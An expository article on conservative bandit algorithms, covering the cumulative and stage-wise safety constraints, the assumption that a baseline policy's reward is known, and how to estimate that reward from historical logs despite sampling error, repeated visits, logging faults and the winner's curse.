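# Using historical logs as the safety baseline for a learning system: when a deployed policy's performance can be treated as known

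## How a learning system is held to an existing strategy's performance

Conservative bandit algorithms try out new ways of acting while keeping their total reward close to what an existing strategy would have earned. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduced the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a small sum for every click on its landing page. Its engineers have worked out over the years which content to show, but the manager suspects that another choice would earn more and wants an algorithm to find it. Zonlex needs cash for its daily operations and cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. Standard learning algorithms could break this limit early on because they experiment most heavily at the start.

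Zonlex could run an ordinary A/B test and send a tenth of its traffic to new designs, which caps the loss at 10%. But when the two best designs earn nearly the same, the test needs a very long time to separate them, and stopping early gives up part of the possible gain. A conservative algorithm is more flexible because it explores when past earnings are high enough to keep the total loss within the permitted limit, and returns to the old strategy when they are not.

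### Basic terms

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation, here a page design for each visitor. The baseline policy is the rule the company already uses, and the system falls back on it whenever an experiment looks too risky. An action's expected reward is the average reward it would give over many repetitions in the same situation. If a click gives a reward of 1, no click gives 0, and half of all visitors click on the usual design, that design has an expected reward of 0.5.

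The word "bandit" comes from slot machines. A gambler who pulls one arm learns what that machine pays but nothing about the machine beside it. Logged data, which records past situations, the actions taken and the rewards observed, has the same gap. A line in Zonlex's log might show that a visitor on a phone saw the usual design and clicked once, but not what that visitor would have done with another design. To find out, the company has to show other designs to some visitors. Choosing an action partly to learn from its outcome is called exploration.

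Regret is the expected reward lost by not taking the best action every time. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the default action had an expected reward of 0.5, the best alternative 0.6 and three other alternatives 0.4. A company that stayed with the default for 1,000 visits would still have a regret of 100, because it would lose an expected 0.1 per visit.

The algorithms can't observe an expected reward directly, so they use a confidence set, a range of values that contains the true value except with a small probability δ. For example, after 60 clicks in 100 visits, a standard confidence interval for the click rate with δ = 0.05 runs from about 0.50 to 0.70. An algorithm that checks its intervals after every visit needs wider ones, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value.

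Logs can also be used to estimate the value of a policy that did not produce them, provided that the old policy sometimes took the actions the new one would take. Importance weighting multiplies each logged reward by the new policy's probability of taking the logged action, divided by the old policy's probability. Suppose the old policy chose between two designs at random, showing A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Of 1,000 visitors, 900 saw A and clicked 450 times, and 100 saw B and clicked 60 times. A new policy would show each design with probability 0.5. Each click on A then counts 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times, and each click on B counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times. The weighted total is 250 + 300 = 550 clicks, so the new policy's estimated reward is 0.55 clicks per visitor.

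### The cumulative and the stage-wise constraint

Write r(aₛ) for the expected reward of the action the system takes in round s, and r(bₛ) for that of the action the baseline policy would have taken. The tolerance α is the largest fraction of the baseline's cumulative reward that the new system may lose, 0.1 for Zonlex. The cumulative constraint requires, at every round t,

r(a₁) + … + r(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × [r(b₁) + … + r(bₜ)].

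The budget is the left side minus the right side, which is the reward earned so far minus the minimum that the guarantee requires. When the baseline policy makes the decision (a baseline round), Zonlex earns 0.5 and the guarantee requires 0.45, so the budget grows by 0.05. When the learning algorithm makes the decision (an exploratory round), the budget may shrink. A design that nobody clicks reduces it by 0.45, nine times the amount that a baseline round adds.

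The probability that the inequality holds in every round must be at least 1 − δ. An earlier algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, meets the requirement only at the end of the planning period. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, it had low regret but explored early and violated the constraint before the period ended, which a company short of cash cannot accept. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) proposes an intermediate requirement, in which a manager checks the constraint every few days, say, and the algorithm has until the next check to make up for bad choices.

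All the quantities in the inequality are expected rewards, but a finance department sees only the rewards actually received. Even without any learning, the usual design gets fewer than 45 clicks in 100 visits about 14% of the time by chance, and the constraint does not account for such shortfalls. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead constrains the rewards actually received, in a setting where the default action gives a known, constant reward.

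The bookkeeping also relies on baseline rounds being safe. They are safe on a website, because showing one visitor a poor page doesn't affect the next visitor. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the cumulative constraint to problems in which actions change the situations that follow. In these problems, an experiment can leave the system in a situation so bad that even the baseline policy cannot easily recover.

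A cumulative constraint permits very bad individual decisions as long as earlier rounds have built up enough slack. After 100 baseline rounds Zonlex has a budget of 5, enough to show eleven visitors in a row a page that nobody would ever click. That may be tolerable on a website, but not in a hospital. The stage-wise constraint applies to each decision separately. In every round t, r(aₜ) must be at least (1 − α) × r(bₜ), so no visitor may see a page with an expected reward below 0.45. Khezeli and Bitar (2020) were the first to study this constraint, in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, motivate it with clinical trials, where experimentation should harm no single patient, and with recommender systems that must never show a user something they would strongly dislike. A constraint that holds only on average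 over situations loses this protection, because slack in one situation can offset a violation in another. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) makes this point about a related limit on costs.

The stage-wise constraint is stricter than the cumulative one. Khezeli and Bitar show that a policy that satisfies the stage-wise constraint in every round also satisfies the cumulative constraint, provided the failure probabilities of the rounds sum to at most δ.

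Under the stage-wise constraint, an algorithm can't use surplus reward from earlier rounds to offset later losses, so it explores by mixing a small random part into the baseline's action. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) gives the random part a weight of αr_l/(S + r_h), where r_l and r_h are the lowest and highest expected rewards of the baseline and S limits how harmful the random part can be. With α = 0.1, a baseline reward fixed at 0.5 and S = 1, the weight is 1/30. In the worst case, the expected reward of the mixture is (29/30) × 0.5 − 1/30 = 0.45, exactly the permitted minimum. This method works for actions that can be blended, such as doses, but is less useful for choosing between two web pages.

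### How Conservative UCB and CLUCB decide

Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, adds a safety test to a standard method called UCB, short for upper confidence bound. UCB computes a confidence interval for each action's expected reward and takes the action whose interval reaches highest, on the principle that an action which might be very good deserves a try. The conservative version goes through these steps in each round:

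1. Propose the optimistic action, the one with the highest upper bound.
2. Value that action, along with every exploratory round so far, at the lower end of its current interval.
3. Add the credit from baseline rounds: their number times μ₀, the baseline's expected reward.
4. Compare the sum with the required total, (1 − α) × t × μ₀.
5. Take the proposed action if the sum reaches the required total, and otherwise play the baseline.

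Suppose Zonlex has α = 0.1, μ₀ = 0.5 and a single new design. Nothing is known about the design at first, so its upper bound is high and its lower bound is 0.

| Round | Credit from baseline rounds | Worst value of exploratory rounds, including the proposed one | Required total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8 × 0.5 = 4.00 | 0 | 0.9 × 9 × 0.5 = 4.05 | baseline |
| 10 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.50 | 0 | 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 = 4.50 | new design |
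| 11 | 9 × 0.5 = 4.50 | 0 | 0.9 × 11 × 0.5 = 4.95 | baseline |
| 200 | 180 × 0.5 = 90.00 | 20 × 0.3 = 6.00 | 0.9 × 200 × 0.5 = 90.00 | new design |

For nine rounds the test fails, so the system uses the existing strategy and builds up a surplus. By round 10 the surplus is just enough to cover one visit that might earn nothing, and trying the new design uses it up. As long as the new design's lower bound stays at 0, one visitor in ten sees it. If the results of its first 19 tries raise that bound to 0.3 by round 200, the algorithm revalues all the earlier tries at the new bound, which raises the surplus from 0 to 6. Each further try would then reduce the surplus by at most 0.15, so the new design could go to 40 more visitors in a row even if its bound never improved again.

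The test uses the baseline's expected reward twice, as credit for every baseline round already played and to set the requirement for every round since the start. In round 200, it accounts for 90 of the 96 units of credit and all 90 units of the requirement. The algorithm uses the pessimistic end of a range for the new design's reward but a single figure for the baseline's. Wu and colleagues' pseudocode sets both the upper and lower confidence bounds of the default action to μ₀.

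Conservative UCB treats all visitors alike. Its successor, CLUCB (conservative linear UCB), accounts for differences between them. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each action in each round by a list of numbers, its features, which can record the visitor's device as well as the page design. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights. The confidence set is now a region of possible weights. CLUCB proposes the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the region. It then finds the single set of weights in the region that gives the exploratory rounds, including the proposed one, the lowest total expected reward, and uses that total as their worst-case value.

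The rest of the test is the same as before, except that the baseline's value now depends on the visitor. The credit is the sum of the baseline's expected rewards for the visitors who came in the baseline rounds, and the requirement is (1 − α) times the corresponding sum over all rounds. To use CLUCB, the company must therefore know the baseline's expected reward for each kind of visitor, which is considerably more than one overall average. If phone users click on the usual design at a rate of 0.3 and desktop users at 0.7, an overall average of 0.5 overstates what the baseline would have earned on a day of mostly phone traffic.

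CLUCB also doesn't update its confidence set after a round in which it plays the baseline. Kazerouni and colleagues reason that if the company already knows what the baseline earns, playing it again provides no new information. They add that CLUCB could easily update the set after every round, and that they chose the simpler rule mainly for the analysis.

### What the constraint costs

With μ₀ given, Wu and colleagues prove that Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint at every round with probability at least 1 − δ, and that its regret after n rounds is at most of the order

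√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀).

The term √(nKL) is the regret of ordinary UCB without any constraint, and KL/(αμ₀) is the extra regret the constraint causes. K is the number of alternatives to the baseline. L comes from the width of the confidence intervals and grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The product αμ₀ is what one baseline round adds to the budget, which is 0.05 for Zonlex. When each baseline round adds less, the algorithm needs more of them before it can explore, so halving the tolerance α doubles the second term.

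Each round that plays the baseline loses only the gap between the baseline and the best action. When the baseline is close to the best action and the alternatives are clearly worse, the total loss from these rounds is therefore much lower than the formula gives, because a few tries are enough to rule out the alternatives.

The formula is useful for comparing situations but a poor guide for planning. Wu and colleagues also give a version of the bound with all its constants. For their own simulated problem, with four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and α = 0.1, the added term in that version is more than 5,000, whereas never exploring would lead to a regret of only 1,000. In the simulations, the algorithm's regret was much lower than its bound, and over long runs its average regret came close to that of unconstrained UCB.

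The naive way to keep the promise is to save first and learn afterwards. In this method, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, the company plays the default until its savings cover the largest regret that UCB could plausibly incur in all the remaining time, then switches permanently to UCB. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret can then reach √(nKL) *multiplied* by 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 for Zonlex. With K = 4, L = 20 and a million visits, and with constants left out, the bound for Conservative UCB is about 8,900 + 1,600 = 10,500, while BudgetFirst can lose about 179,000. A longer horizon increases BudgetFirst's loss because the company must save for longer against a worst case that will probably never happen, whereas Conservative UCB saves only for the next try.

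Meeting the constraint unavoidably adds some regret. Wu and colleagues show that any algorithm that meets it has regret of at least order K/(αμ₀) on some problems, even if it is given the exact value of μ₀ from the start.

Kazerouni and colleagues prove that CLUCB's added regret stays below a constant however long the system runs, because the algorithm plays the baseline in only a finite number of rounds. They also simulated a problem with 100 actions in which the baseline always took the tenth best. CLUCB satisfied the constraint throughout the first 1,000 rounds at every tolerance they tried. The unconstrained algorithm violated it in a significant number of those rounds, especially when the tolerance was small. However, the simulation gave CLUCB the baseline's true expected reward, so the results are evidence about the algorithm's test but not about the quality of a baseline estimate taken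 from a company's logs.

Both algorithms are more cautious than they need to be. Garcelon and colleagues simulated a version of Conservative UCB that could evaluate the constraint exactly, and its regret was almost the same as that of plain UCB. Most of the added regret therefore comes from valuing exploratory rounds pessimistically, and the constraint itself adds little. Their improved algorithm sums the rewards actually received in those rounds and subtracts a margin for chance. This margin does not depend on the number of features, whereas the corresponding margin in CLUCB grows with the square root of that number. The improved algorithm also considers every action that passes the test, while CLUCB considers only the most optimistic one. It still computes both the baseline's credit and the baseline's requirement from values it is assumed to have.

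### The known-baseline assumption

Under the known-baseline assumption, the algorithm receives the baseline policy's exact expected rewards. Wu and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity and consider it reasonable when a company has long relied on its default action and knows well how it performs.

Kazerouni and colleagues write that it is often reasonable to assume the baseline's performance is known, and later authors cite their reason. The baseline is the company's own strategy, so the company usually has "access to a large amount of data generated by the baseline policy" and with it "a good estimate of its performance".

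This argument moves from large logs to a good estimate of the baseline's rewards, then treats that estimate as exact. Kazerouni and colleagues do not say how much data would be enough, and their test does not account for the error that remains in the estimate. They also caution that even a good estimate may reveal little about other actions, because the data come only from actions the baseline policy chose.

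Both papers also contain variants that learn the baseline's reward while the system runs, and *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) continues that work. Later papers have still assumed that the baseline's reward is known, often citing earlier work without arguing for the assumption. Garcelon and colleagues assume that the algorithm can evaluate the baseline's total expected reward up to any round. They call this "often reasonable" because historical data can provide an estimate, citing Kazerouni and colleagues. Moradipari and colleagues cite the same paper to support their statement that the learner has an accurate estimate. They extend the reasoning to the upper and lower limits on the baseline's reward, arguing that a past strategy will have produced plenty of data.

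Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, repeat the justification almost word for word, with a farmer in place of the company. Their system recommends seed, and the baseline policy is the farmer's usual choice. The justification has to support a stronger assumption here than in the original, because the safety test uses the baseline's expected reward under the actual weather and soil conditions, while the learner sees only a forecast of them. Years of harvest records might show how the usual seed does on average, or in a dry year, but the system cannot learn from them which kind of year this one will be.

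Other papers reduce the argument to a phrase or omit it. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* assumes a known constant reward "for ease of analysis" and cites previous work. Afsharrad and colleagues study a network of learners that each observe only their own local rewards, and assume that every learner knows the baseline's value, "for example from historical data". That value is an average over the whole network, so one learner's own logs would not contain it, and someone would first have to pool the records. Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, say only that the baseline's action and its reward "are known to the learner", and cite earlier papers.

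The assumption is even harder to satisfy in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026), where users only say which of two items they prefer instead of giving ratings. The paper scores each item by the probability that it would beat the best item available in that round, and its formal definition of the constraint takes the baseline's scores as known. A company would have trouble getting these scores from its logs, because they depend on how the baseline compares with the best item, which the algorithm is still trying to find. The paper also shows that CLUCB's test, used unchanged, can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds even when the baseline's utilities are known exactly, because comparisons reveal only differences between items and not their overall level.

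Deb and colleagues also show that known bounds on the baseline's score can replace exact scores. Khezeli and Bitar's earlier learner needs only a lower bound on the baseline's expected reward, and the company sets its safety threshold below that bound. The resulting guarantee is weaker. If Zonlex knew only that its expected reward was at least 0.48, a tolerance of 10% would commit it to 0.432 per visitor, rather than the 0.45 required if it knew the value was exactly 0.5.

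## Estimating the baseline's reward from its own logs

A company with large logs but no exact figure for its baseline's reward has to estimate it from them, and how hard that is depends on the algorithm that will use the estimate. Conservative UCB needs only the overall average, μ₀, while CLUCB needs the baseline's expected reward in every situation that arises. A log that gives a very precise estimate of the overall average can still leave the rewards in particular situations highly uncertain.

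### When an overall average is not enough

An accurate overall average can cause errors in CLUCB's safety test even if the mix of visitors never changes. Suppose again that phone users click on the usual design at a rate of 0.3 and desktop users at 0.7, and that each group makes up half of Zonlex's visitors. Over 1,000 rounds, the algorithm tries new designs on 200 desktop visitors and uses the baseline for the other 500 phone users and 300 desktop users. The usual design earns 150 + 210 = 360 expected clicks from those 800 visitors. If the company credits each baseline round with the overall average of 0.5, it counts 400. The required total is still correct, because it covers all 1,000 visitors (0.9 × 500 = 450). The company therefore overestimates its expected clicks by 40, while the guarantee permits a total loss of only 50.

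The average fails here because the algorithm explores more with one group of visitors than with the other. If it explored equally often with phone and desktop users, the credit would also be right. Under the stage-wise constraint, an overall average fails however the algorithm explores, because the correct minimum is 0.27 for a phone user and 0.63 for a desktop user. A single minimum of 0.45 would permit a desktop design that loses 36% of the clicks and would forbid the usual design on phones.

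### From records to an interval

Getting from raw records to an estimate takes five steps:

1. Define the reward exactly as the learning algorithm will count it. A click within ten minutes and a click within a day are different rewards with different averages.
2. Choose a time window made up of whole weeks, since weekday and weekend visitors may behave differently. A longer window adds records but also reaches back to conditions that may have changed.
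3. Separate the records by policy version, and keep those of the version that will serve as the baseline.
4. Average the rewards and attach a confidence interval.
5. If the algorithm needs situation-specific values, repeat the calculation for each situation or fit a model that predicts the reward from the situation.

Suppose 5% of visitors click. With n independent impressions (page views), the 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/n) on either side of the estimate. An error of 1% of the click rate is 0.05 percentage points, or 0.0005. Reaching it takes

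n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0005² ≈ 730,000 impressions.

Estimating a rarer reward with the same relative precision takes more records. A click rate of 50% requires about 38,000 impressions, and a rate of 0.5% requires about 7.6 million. For revenue, the number depends on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. If a few big orders make the standard deviation ten times the average revenue per visit, the company needs about 3.8 million visits.

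How long this takes depends on traffic. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a Microsoft system that learns which content to show. Its users included the news portal MSN, the media site Complex and TrackRevenue, a company that optimises landing pages for advertisements. The table applies the 5% example to their reported traffic. For MSN, which received thousands of requests per second, the table uses 1,000.

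| Site | Traffic | Time for a 1% error in the overall average | Time for a 1% error in each of 1,000 equally common situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 35,000 a day | 3 weeks | 57 years |
| TrackRevenue | 200,000 a day | 4 days | 10 years |
| MSN | 1,000 a second | 12 minutes | 8 days |

Even MSN should not stop after 12 minutes, because the result would describe only the people who read the news in those 12 minutes.

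The times in the last column are long because each situation needs its own 730,000 impressions. If a company instead spreads a total of 730,000 over 1,000 situations, each gets 730, and the error in each is about 1.6 percentage points, or 32% of the click rate. At 95% confidence, about 50 of the 1,000 intervals will also miss their true values. For all 1,000 to contain their true values with 95% probability, each must extend about 3.3 points either way, or two thirds of the click rate.

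A model that shares information between situations can reduce this error. CLUCB assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of features. If that is true with 20 features, the company has to estimate 20 weights instead of 1,000 separate averages. With the same 730,000 impressions, the typical error for a situation in the log falls from 1.6 points to about 0.22 points, or 4.5% of the click rate.

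The value of this precision depends on how good the model is. If phone users respond to a design in a way that no weighted sum of the features can express, more data will not remove the error. Flexible models such as random forests can fit more complicated patterns, but they need regularisation, which pulls their predictions towards a default value to stop them fitting noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that the resulting bias can be small on data like the training data but large under a policy that acts differently.

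Estimating the baseline's reward from its own log is easier because the model is trained on data from the policy it evaluates, but the estimates can still be wrong for rare situations. Consider a model that gives the overall click rate of 5% as much weight as 200 records. For a situation with 50 records and a true rate of 10%, it predicts (50 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.05)/250 = 6% on average. If the true rate is 2%, it predicts 4.4%. The model therefore underestimates the baseline's click rate in rare situations where the rate is above average and overestimates it where the rate is below average. A company can check for these errors by holding back some records and comparing predicted with actual clicks separately for common and rare situations, since a single accuracy score would mostly reflect the common ones.

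### Repeated visits

All these figures assume that impressions are independent, but the same people often come back. Someone who ignored the page yesterday will probably ignore it today, so a tenth visit from that person adds less information than a first visit from someone new. If every user makes m visits and ρ is the correlation between two visits by the same user, n impressions are worth only

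n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose the 730,000 impressions come from 73,000 users with ten visits each, and ρ is 0.1. That correlation means that users' personal click rates vary around the 5% average with a standard deviation of about 7 points, as they would if many people never clicked and a few clicked often. The effective sample is then 730,000/1.9, or about 384,000, and the error rises from 1% to 1.4% of the click rate.

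A few heavy users make this worse. In that case, m should be the average number of visits per user weighted by impressions, which can be far above the plain average. If m is 50 in this example, the effective sample drops to about 124,000 and the error rises to 2.4%.

The repetition can be strong, as in accounting data from the software company Intuit. In *Observational Policy Ranking for SMB Financial Guidance from Multi-Action Accounting Logs*, Harsola, Subrahmaniam and colleagues (2026) use 85,078 monthly records from only 7,505 firms. Each record's reward compares the eleven months after a business decision with the eleven months before it, so two consecutive records of one firm share ten of their eleven outcome months. If a firm's records were perfectly correlated, the correct interval for an average would be about 3.4 times as wide as one that treats them as independent. Harsola and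 colleagues compute their intervals by resampling whole firms instead of single records, so each firm's records stay together. A website can resample whole users in the same way.

Grouping visits by user only works if the log identifies users reliably. Microsoft's experimentation team warns that identifiers stored in cookies are unstable because people can clear cookies. One person may then appear in the log as several, and an interval that groups visits by cookie will still be too narrow.

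### What the baseline's log leaves out

Kazerouni and colleagues urge caution about actions outside the baseline's log because, in CLUCB, baseline data may determine the unknown weights only "in a limited subspace", meaning for some combinations of features but not others.

Suppose a page is described by two features, a large picture and a discount banner, with unknown weights θ₁ and θ₂. The baseline page always has both, and 5% of visitors click on it. We can learn from the log that θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.05, but not the value of either weight. For example, θ₁ could be 0.05 and θ₂ could be 0, or θ₁ could be 0.08 and θ₂ could be −0.03. A page with only the picture has an expected reward of θ₁, which remains unknown however many visitors see the baseline page.

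The width of CLUCB's confidence interval has the same limit. For an action with features φ, the interval extends β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ) on either side of the estimate. V is the sum of φφᵀ over all past records, plus λ times the identity matrix, where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The factor β depends on the noise and the required confidence, and grows only slowly with the number of records. With λ = 1, a million records of the baseline page shrink the square root for that page from 1.41 to 0.001. For the page with only the picture, they shrink it from 1 to about 0.71, where it stays however many more baseline records are added.

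The safety test needs the baseline's reward only for actions the baseline takes, so estimating it doesn't require rewards for other actions. Those missing rewards matter when a company wants to use the same log to judge a different policy. Agarwal and colleagues report that the old systems at their content sites never experimented and therefore could not evaluate articles they had not picked.

One exception is a fixed rule in Microsoft's cloud service, which waited ten minutes for an unresponsive machine to recover before moving its work elsewhere. Because the log recorded when each machine recovered, Agarwal and colleagues could work out what would have happened after a wait of one minute or five. They estimated from this log alone that a learned policy would reduce wasted time by 19%. Once the new policy begins to cut waits short, its log no longer contains the outcomes of longer waits.

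Logs may also contain too few records of some actions to estimate their effects reliably. Harsola and colleagues started with 44 kinds of business change and kept the 34 for which the training data had at least 100 records with the change and 100 without it. One of their methods then multiplies each estimated effect by n/(n + 2,000), where n is the number of times the change occurred. A change that occurred 100 times keeps less than 5% of its estimated effect, and one that occurred 2,000 times keeps half. Without such a correction, a search for the best change would tend to pick rare ones whose results happened to be good.

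Thin coverage affects the baseline estimate when new situations appear. If Zonlex has never had visitors on tablets, its log contains no direct evidence of how the usual design performs on tablets, and a model can only extrapolate from phones and desktops.

### Faults in the log

A confidence interval accounts for chance variation but not for errors in the records, which do not shrink as the log grows. At 730,000 impressions, a fault that moves the click rate by 2% already adds more error to the estimate than chance variation does.

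Rewards that arrive late are a common source of error in the estimate. If purchases come in evenly over the week after a visit, and a company extracts the last 28 days of data today, the visits from the final week lack half their purchases on average, so the total is 12.5% too low. When the late reward is a penalty, the estimate is too high instead. One application of the Decision Service answers technical support questions and receives a large negative reward when a customer asks for a human, so late reports of these requests would make its baseline look too good.

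To avoid this, the Decision Service waits the same fixed time for every decision (ten minutes at MSN) and records a default such as zero if no reward has arrived. Clicks after the cut-off don't count, which is harmless as long as the company applies the same cut-off to the baseline and the new system. For an existing log, the company can leave out visits that haven't had the full waiting time, then check whether the average reward still falls as visits get more recent.

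Several other faults are easier to describe. The figures in the table assume a true click rate of 5%.

| Fault | Effect on the average | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing records | Too low if clicks are missing, too high if visits without clicks are. Losing 2% of all records, none of them with a click, turns 5% into 5.1%. | Compare daily totals with an independent count, such as server requests or invoices. |
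| Duplicated records | Too high if clicks appear twice, too low if visits without clicks do. Random duplicates leave the average alone but make the interval too narrow, by 29% if every record appears twice. | Give every decision a unique key and count repeats. |
| Automated traffic | Too low if programs load pages without clicking, too high if they click. If programs that never click make up a tenth of visits, 5% turns into 4.5%. | Recompute the average without visitors whose speed or volume is implausible for a person. |
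| Mixed policy versions | Shifts towards the other version's rate. If half the records come from a version with a rate of 4%, the average is 4.5%. | Store the policy's identifier with every decision and average each version separately. |
| Changed reward definition | Either direction. Revenue before refunds is higher than revenue after refunds. | Recompute all rewards from the raw events under one definition, and look for jumps on the dates of software releases. |

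The policy version should include everything that affects what the visitor sees. At MSN and Complex, business rules applied after the algorithm's choice changed over time, so the same algorithm could produce different pages in different months. Definitions can also change without notice. TrackRevenue's old system used click statistics as an input, and Agarwal and colleagues needed several weeks to reproduce them consistently, partly because the company had changed how it collected them.

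When the log mixes baseline decisions with experiments, the company needs importance weighting to recover the baseline's average reward, and this relies on correctly recorded probabilities. At MSN, for example, editors sometimes lock a story in place, which can override the algorithm's choice. A typical system then logs the locked story with the probability of the story the algorithm originally picked.

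This can distort the estimate badly. Suppose the algorithm picks among 20 stories at random, with unequal probabilities, and editors replace 10% of its picks with locked stories. A locked story is certain to be shown, so its true probability is 1 and its record should count once. Importance weighting instead divides by the probability p of the discarded pick, and the average of 1/p over such picks is 20, the number of stories. If the baseline would also have shown the locked stories, each of these records counts 20 times on average. With equal rewards for all stories, the estimate is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 times the true value. If the baseline would never have shown them, these records get zero weight and the estimate is 10% too low.

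Both errors show up in the average weight over the whole log, where records that don't match the baseline's choice have a weight of 0. If the probabilities are correct, this average is about 1. In the example, it would be 2.9 with one error and 0.9 with the other.

Some logging faults distort the estimates for particular situations but leave the overall average intact. This can happen when the log stores a link to a visitor's profile instead of a copy, and another program later updates the profile. Suppose 1,000 sports fans see a sports story and 100 click, while 1,000 other visitors see it and 50 click. The site then marks those 50 as sports fans. An analyst later finds 1,050 fans with 150 clicks and 950 others with none, so the click rates appear to be 14.3% and 0% instead of 10% and 5%. Saving the features in the log at the moment of the decision prevents this.

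Agarwal and colleagues tested how much such faults matter. They took a day of MSN data, put a fault into a randomly chosen 80% of it and trained a policy on that part. They compared the policy's performance as estimated from the training data with the estimate from the remaining, correct 20%. Without a fault, the two estimates differed by at most 5%.

| Fault in the training data | Factor by which the two estimates differed |
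|---|---|
| Default browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 |
| Clicks on the two most popular articles arrive before the others | 1.3 |
| Missing demographic features | 2.4 |
| Overrides of 10% of actions, with wrong probabilities | 3.0 |
| The chosen action stored as one of the features | 8.7 |

These factors are probably higher than a company would see for its baseline, because a learning algorithm can adapt its policy to a fault in the data and a fixed baseline can't. Several of the faults also wouldn't change a plain average of the baseline's rewards. But Agarwal and colleagues say they have met four of the five faults in practice, all except the reordered clicks, and the same faults could affect a model that predicts the baseline's reward in each situation.

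The most thorough check is to rerun past decisions. The Decision Service stores the ID of the policy behind each decision and derives its random numbers from the decision's key, so engineers can repeat an old run exactly. By looking at where a repeat first differed from the original, they have found missing data, among other problems.

### A strategy chosen because it scored best

A company often adopts a strategy because it won a test, and the winning score is then probably too high. Each score is the strategy's true reward plus chance error, and the strategy with the highest score tends to be one that was lucky. This is called the winner's curse. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish two forms of the error. The first is the difference between the winner's score and the true reward of the best option, and the second is the difference between the winner's score and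 the winner's own true reward. The second matters when estimating a baseline's reward, because the baseline is the option that won.

If all the options are equally good, the size of the error follows from a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). The expected highest of n independent standard normal draws is

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ is the probability of a draw below x. This gives 0.56 for two options, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for 20. The best of 20 equally good strategies therefore looks 1.87 standard errors better than it is. If a company tests 20 page designs on 20,000 visitors each, and all have a true click rate of 5%, the standard error is 0.154 points and the winner scores 5.29% on average. That is nearly 6% too high.

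The bias falls when one option is clearly better, because that option would usually win without luck. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their earlier article gives figures for three options. When the true values are equal, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. The bias falls to 0.54 when neighbouring options are one standard error apart, and to 0.21 when they are two apart. The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 for these gaps because of a simulation error, so the bias shrinks more slowly as the gap grows than they first reported.

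Choosing a separate winner for each situation is riskier. Suppose a company tests five designs, each with a true rate of 5%, in 1,000 situations, with 2,000 visits per design in each situation. Its policy then uses the highest-scoring design in each situation. The winning scores average 5.57%, and because they cover two million visits, the usual interval around that average would extend only 0.03 points either way. Combining situations removes most of the chance variation but not the upward bias, which is present in every situation.

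Bastani and colleagues show a similar effect in the assignment of refugees to cities. They built an artificial version of the problem in which no assignment could raise employment above what random assignment achieves. They then applied a method from earlier research that uses a predictive model to help choose assignments and also uses predictions to measure the benefit. The estimated gain was around 60%, within the 22–75% range that published studies had estimated for real data. Using separate data for the choice and the evaluation does not always help, because both models can share the same bias. The method is widespread. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, 53 relied on a model in this way.

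A much simpler remedy for a long-standing baseline is to take the plain average of only the records from after the launch. Those records played no part in the original choice, so their average is free of this bias. Even if the company includes the test data, the bias soon becomes small. Adding 730,000 later impressions to the 20,000 from the test of 20 designs reduces the average excess from 0.29 points to less than 0.01.

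This works only if the company didn't also select on the later data. If it reviews the strategy every quarter and keeps it only after a good quarter, the latest quarter's result has also been selected for being good. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that when a company tests a change several times, an estimate based only on the tests that the change passed needs a correction for selection.

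If the test data are all there is, the company can split them, choosing the winner on one half and measuring it on the other. This removes the bias but leaves fewer records for each task. Another option is shrinkage, which moves the winner's score towards the average of all the options. In the version that Berman and colleagues examine, the score keeps a weight of

(spread of true rewards)² / [(spread of true rewards)² + (standard error)²].

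If the true click rates of the 20 designs vary with a standard deviation equal to the standard error, this weight is one half. A winner that scores 5.4% among designs that average 5.0% then gets an estimate of 5.2%. The method needs enough options to estimate the spread, and it can underestimate an option that is far better than the rest. In simulations of tests with two options, no method was best in every case. When the options were similar, the least biased method was to split the data, swap the roles of the halves and average the two results. When the options differed greatly, the uncorrected score did best.

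Mudd and colleagues tested shrinkage on 167 Meta experiments that the company had later repeated with new participants. The uncorrected estimates of the relative change in a business metric differed from the repeat results by 0.00128 on average, or about 0.13% of the metric. Their best shrinkage method reduced the average difference by 21%, to 0.00101. These are averages of absolute differences and include chance variation in the repeats, so they don't show how much of the original difference came from selection.

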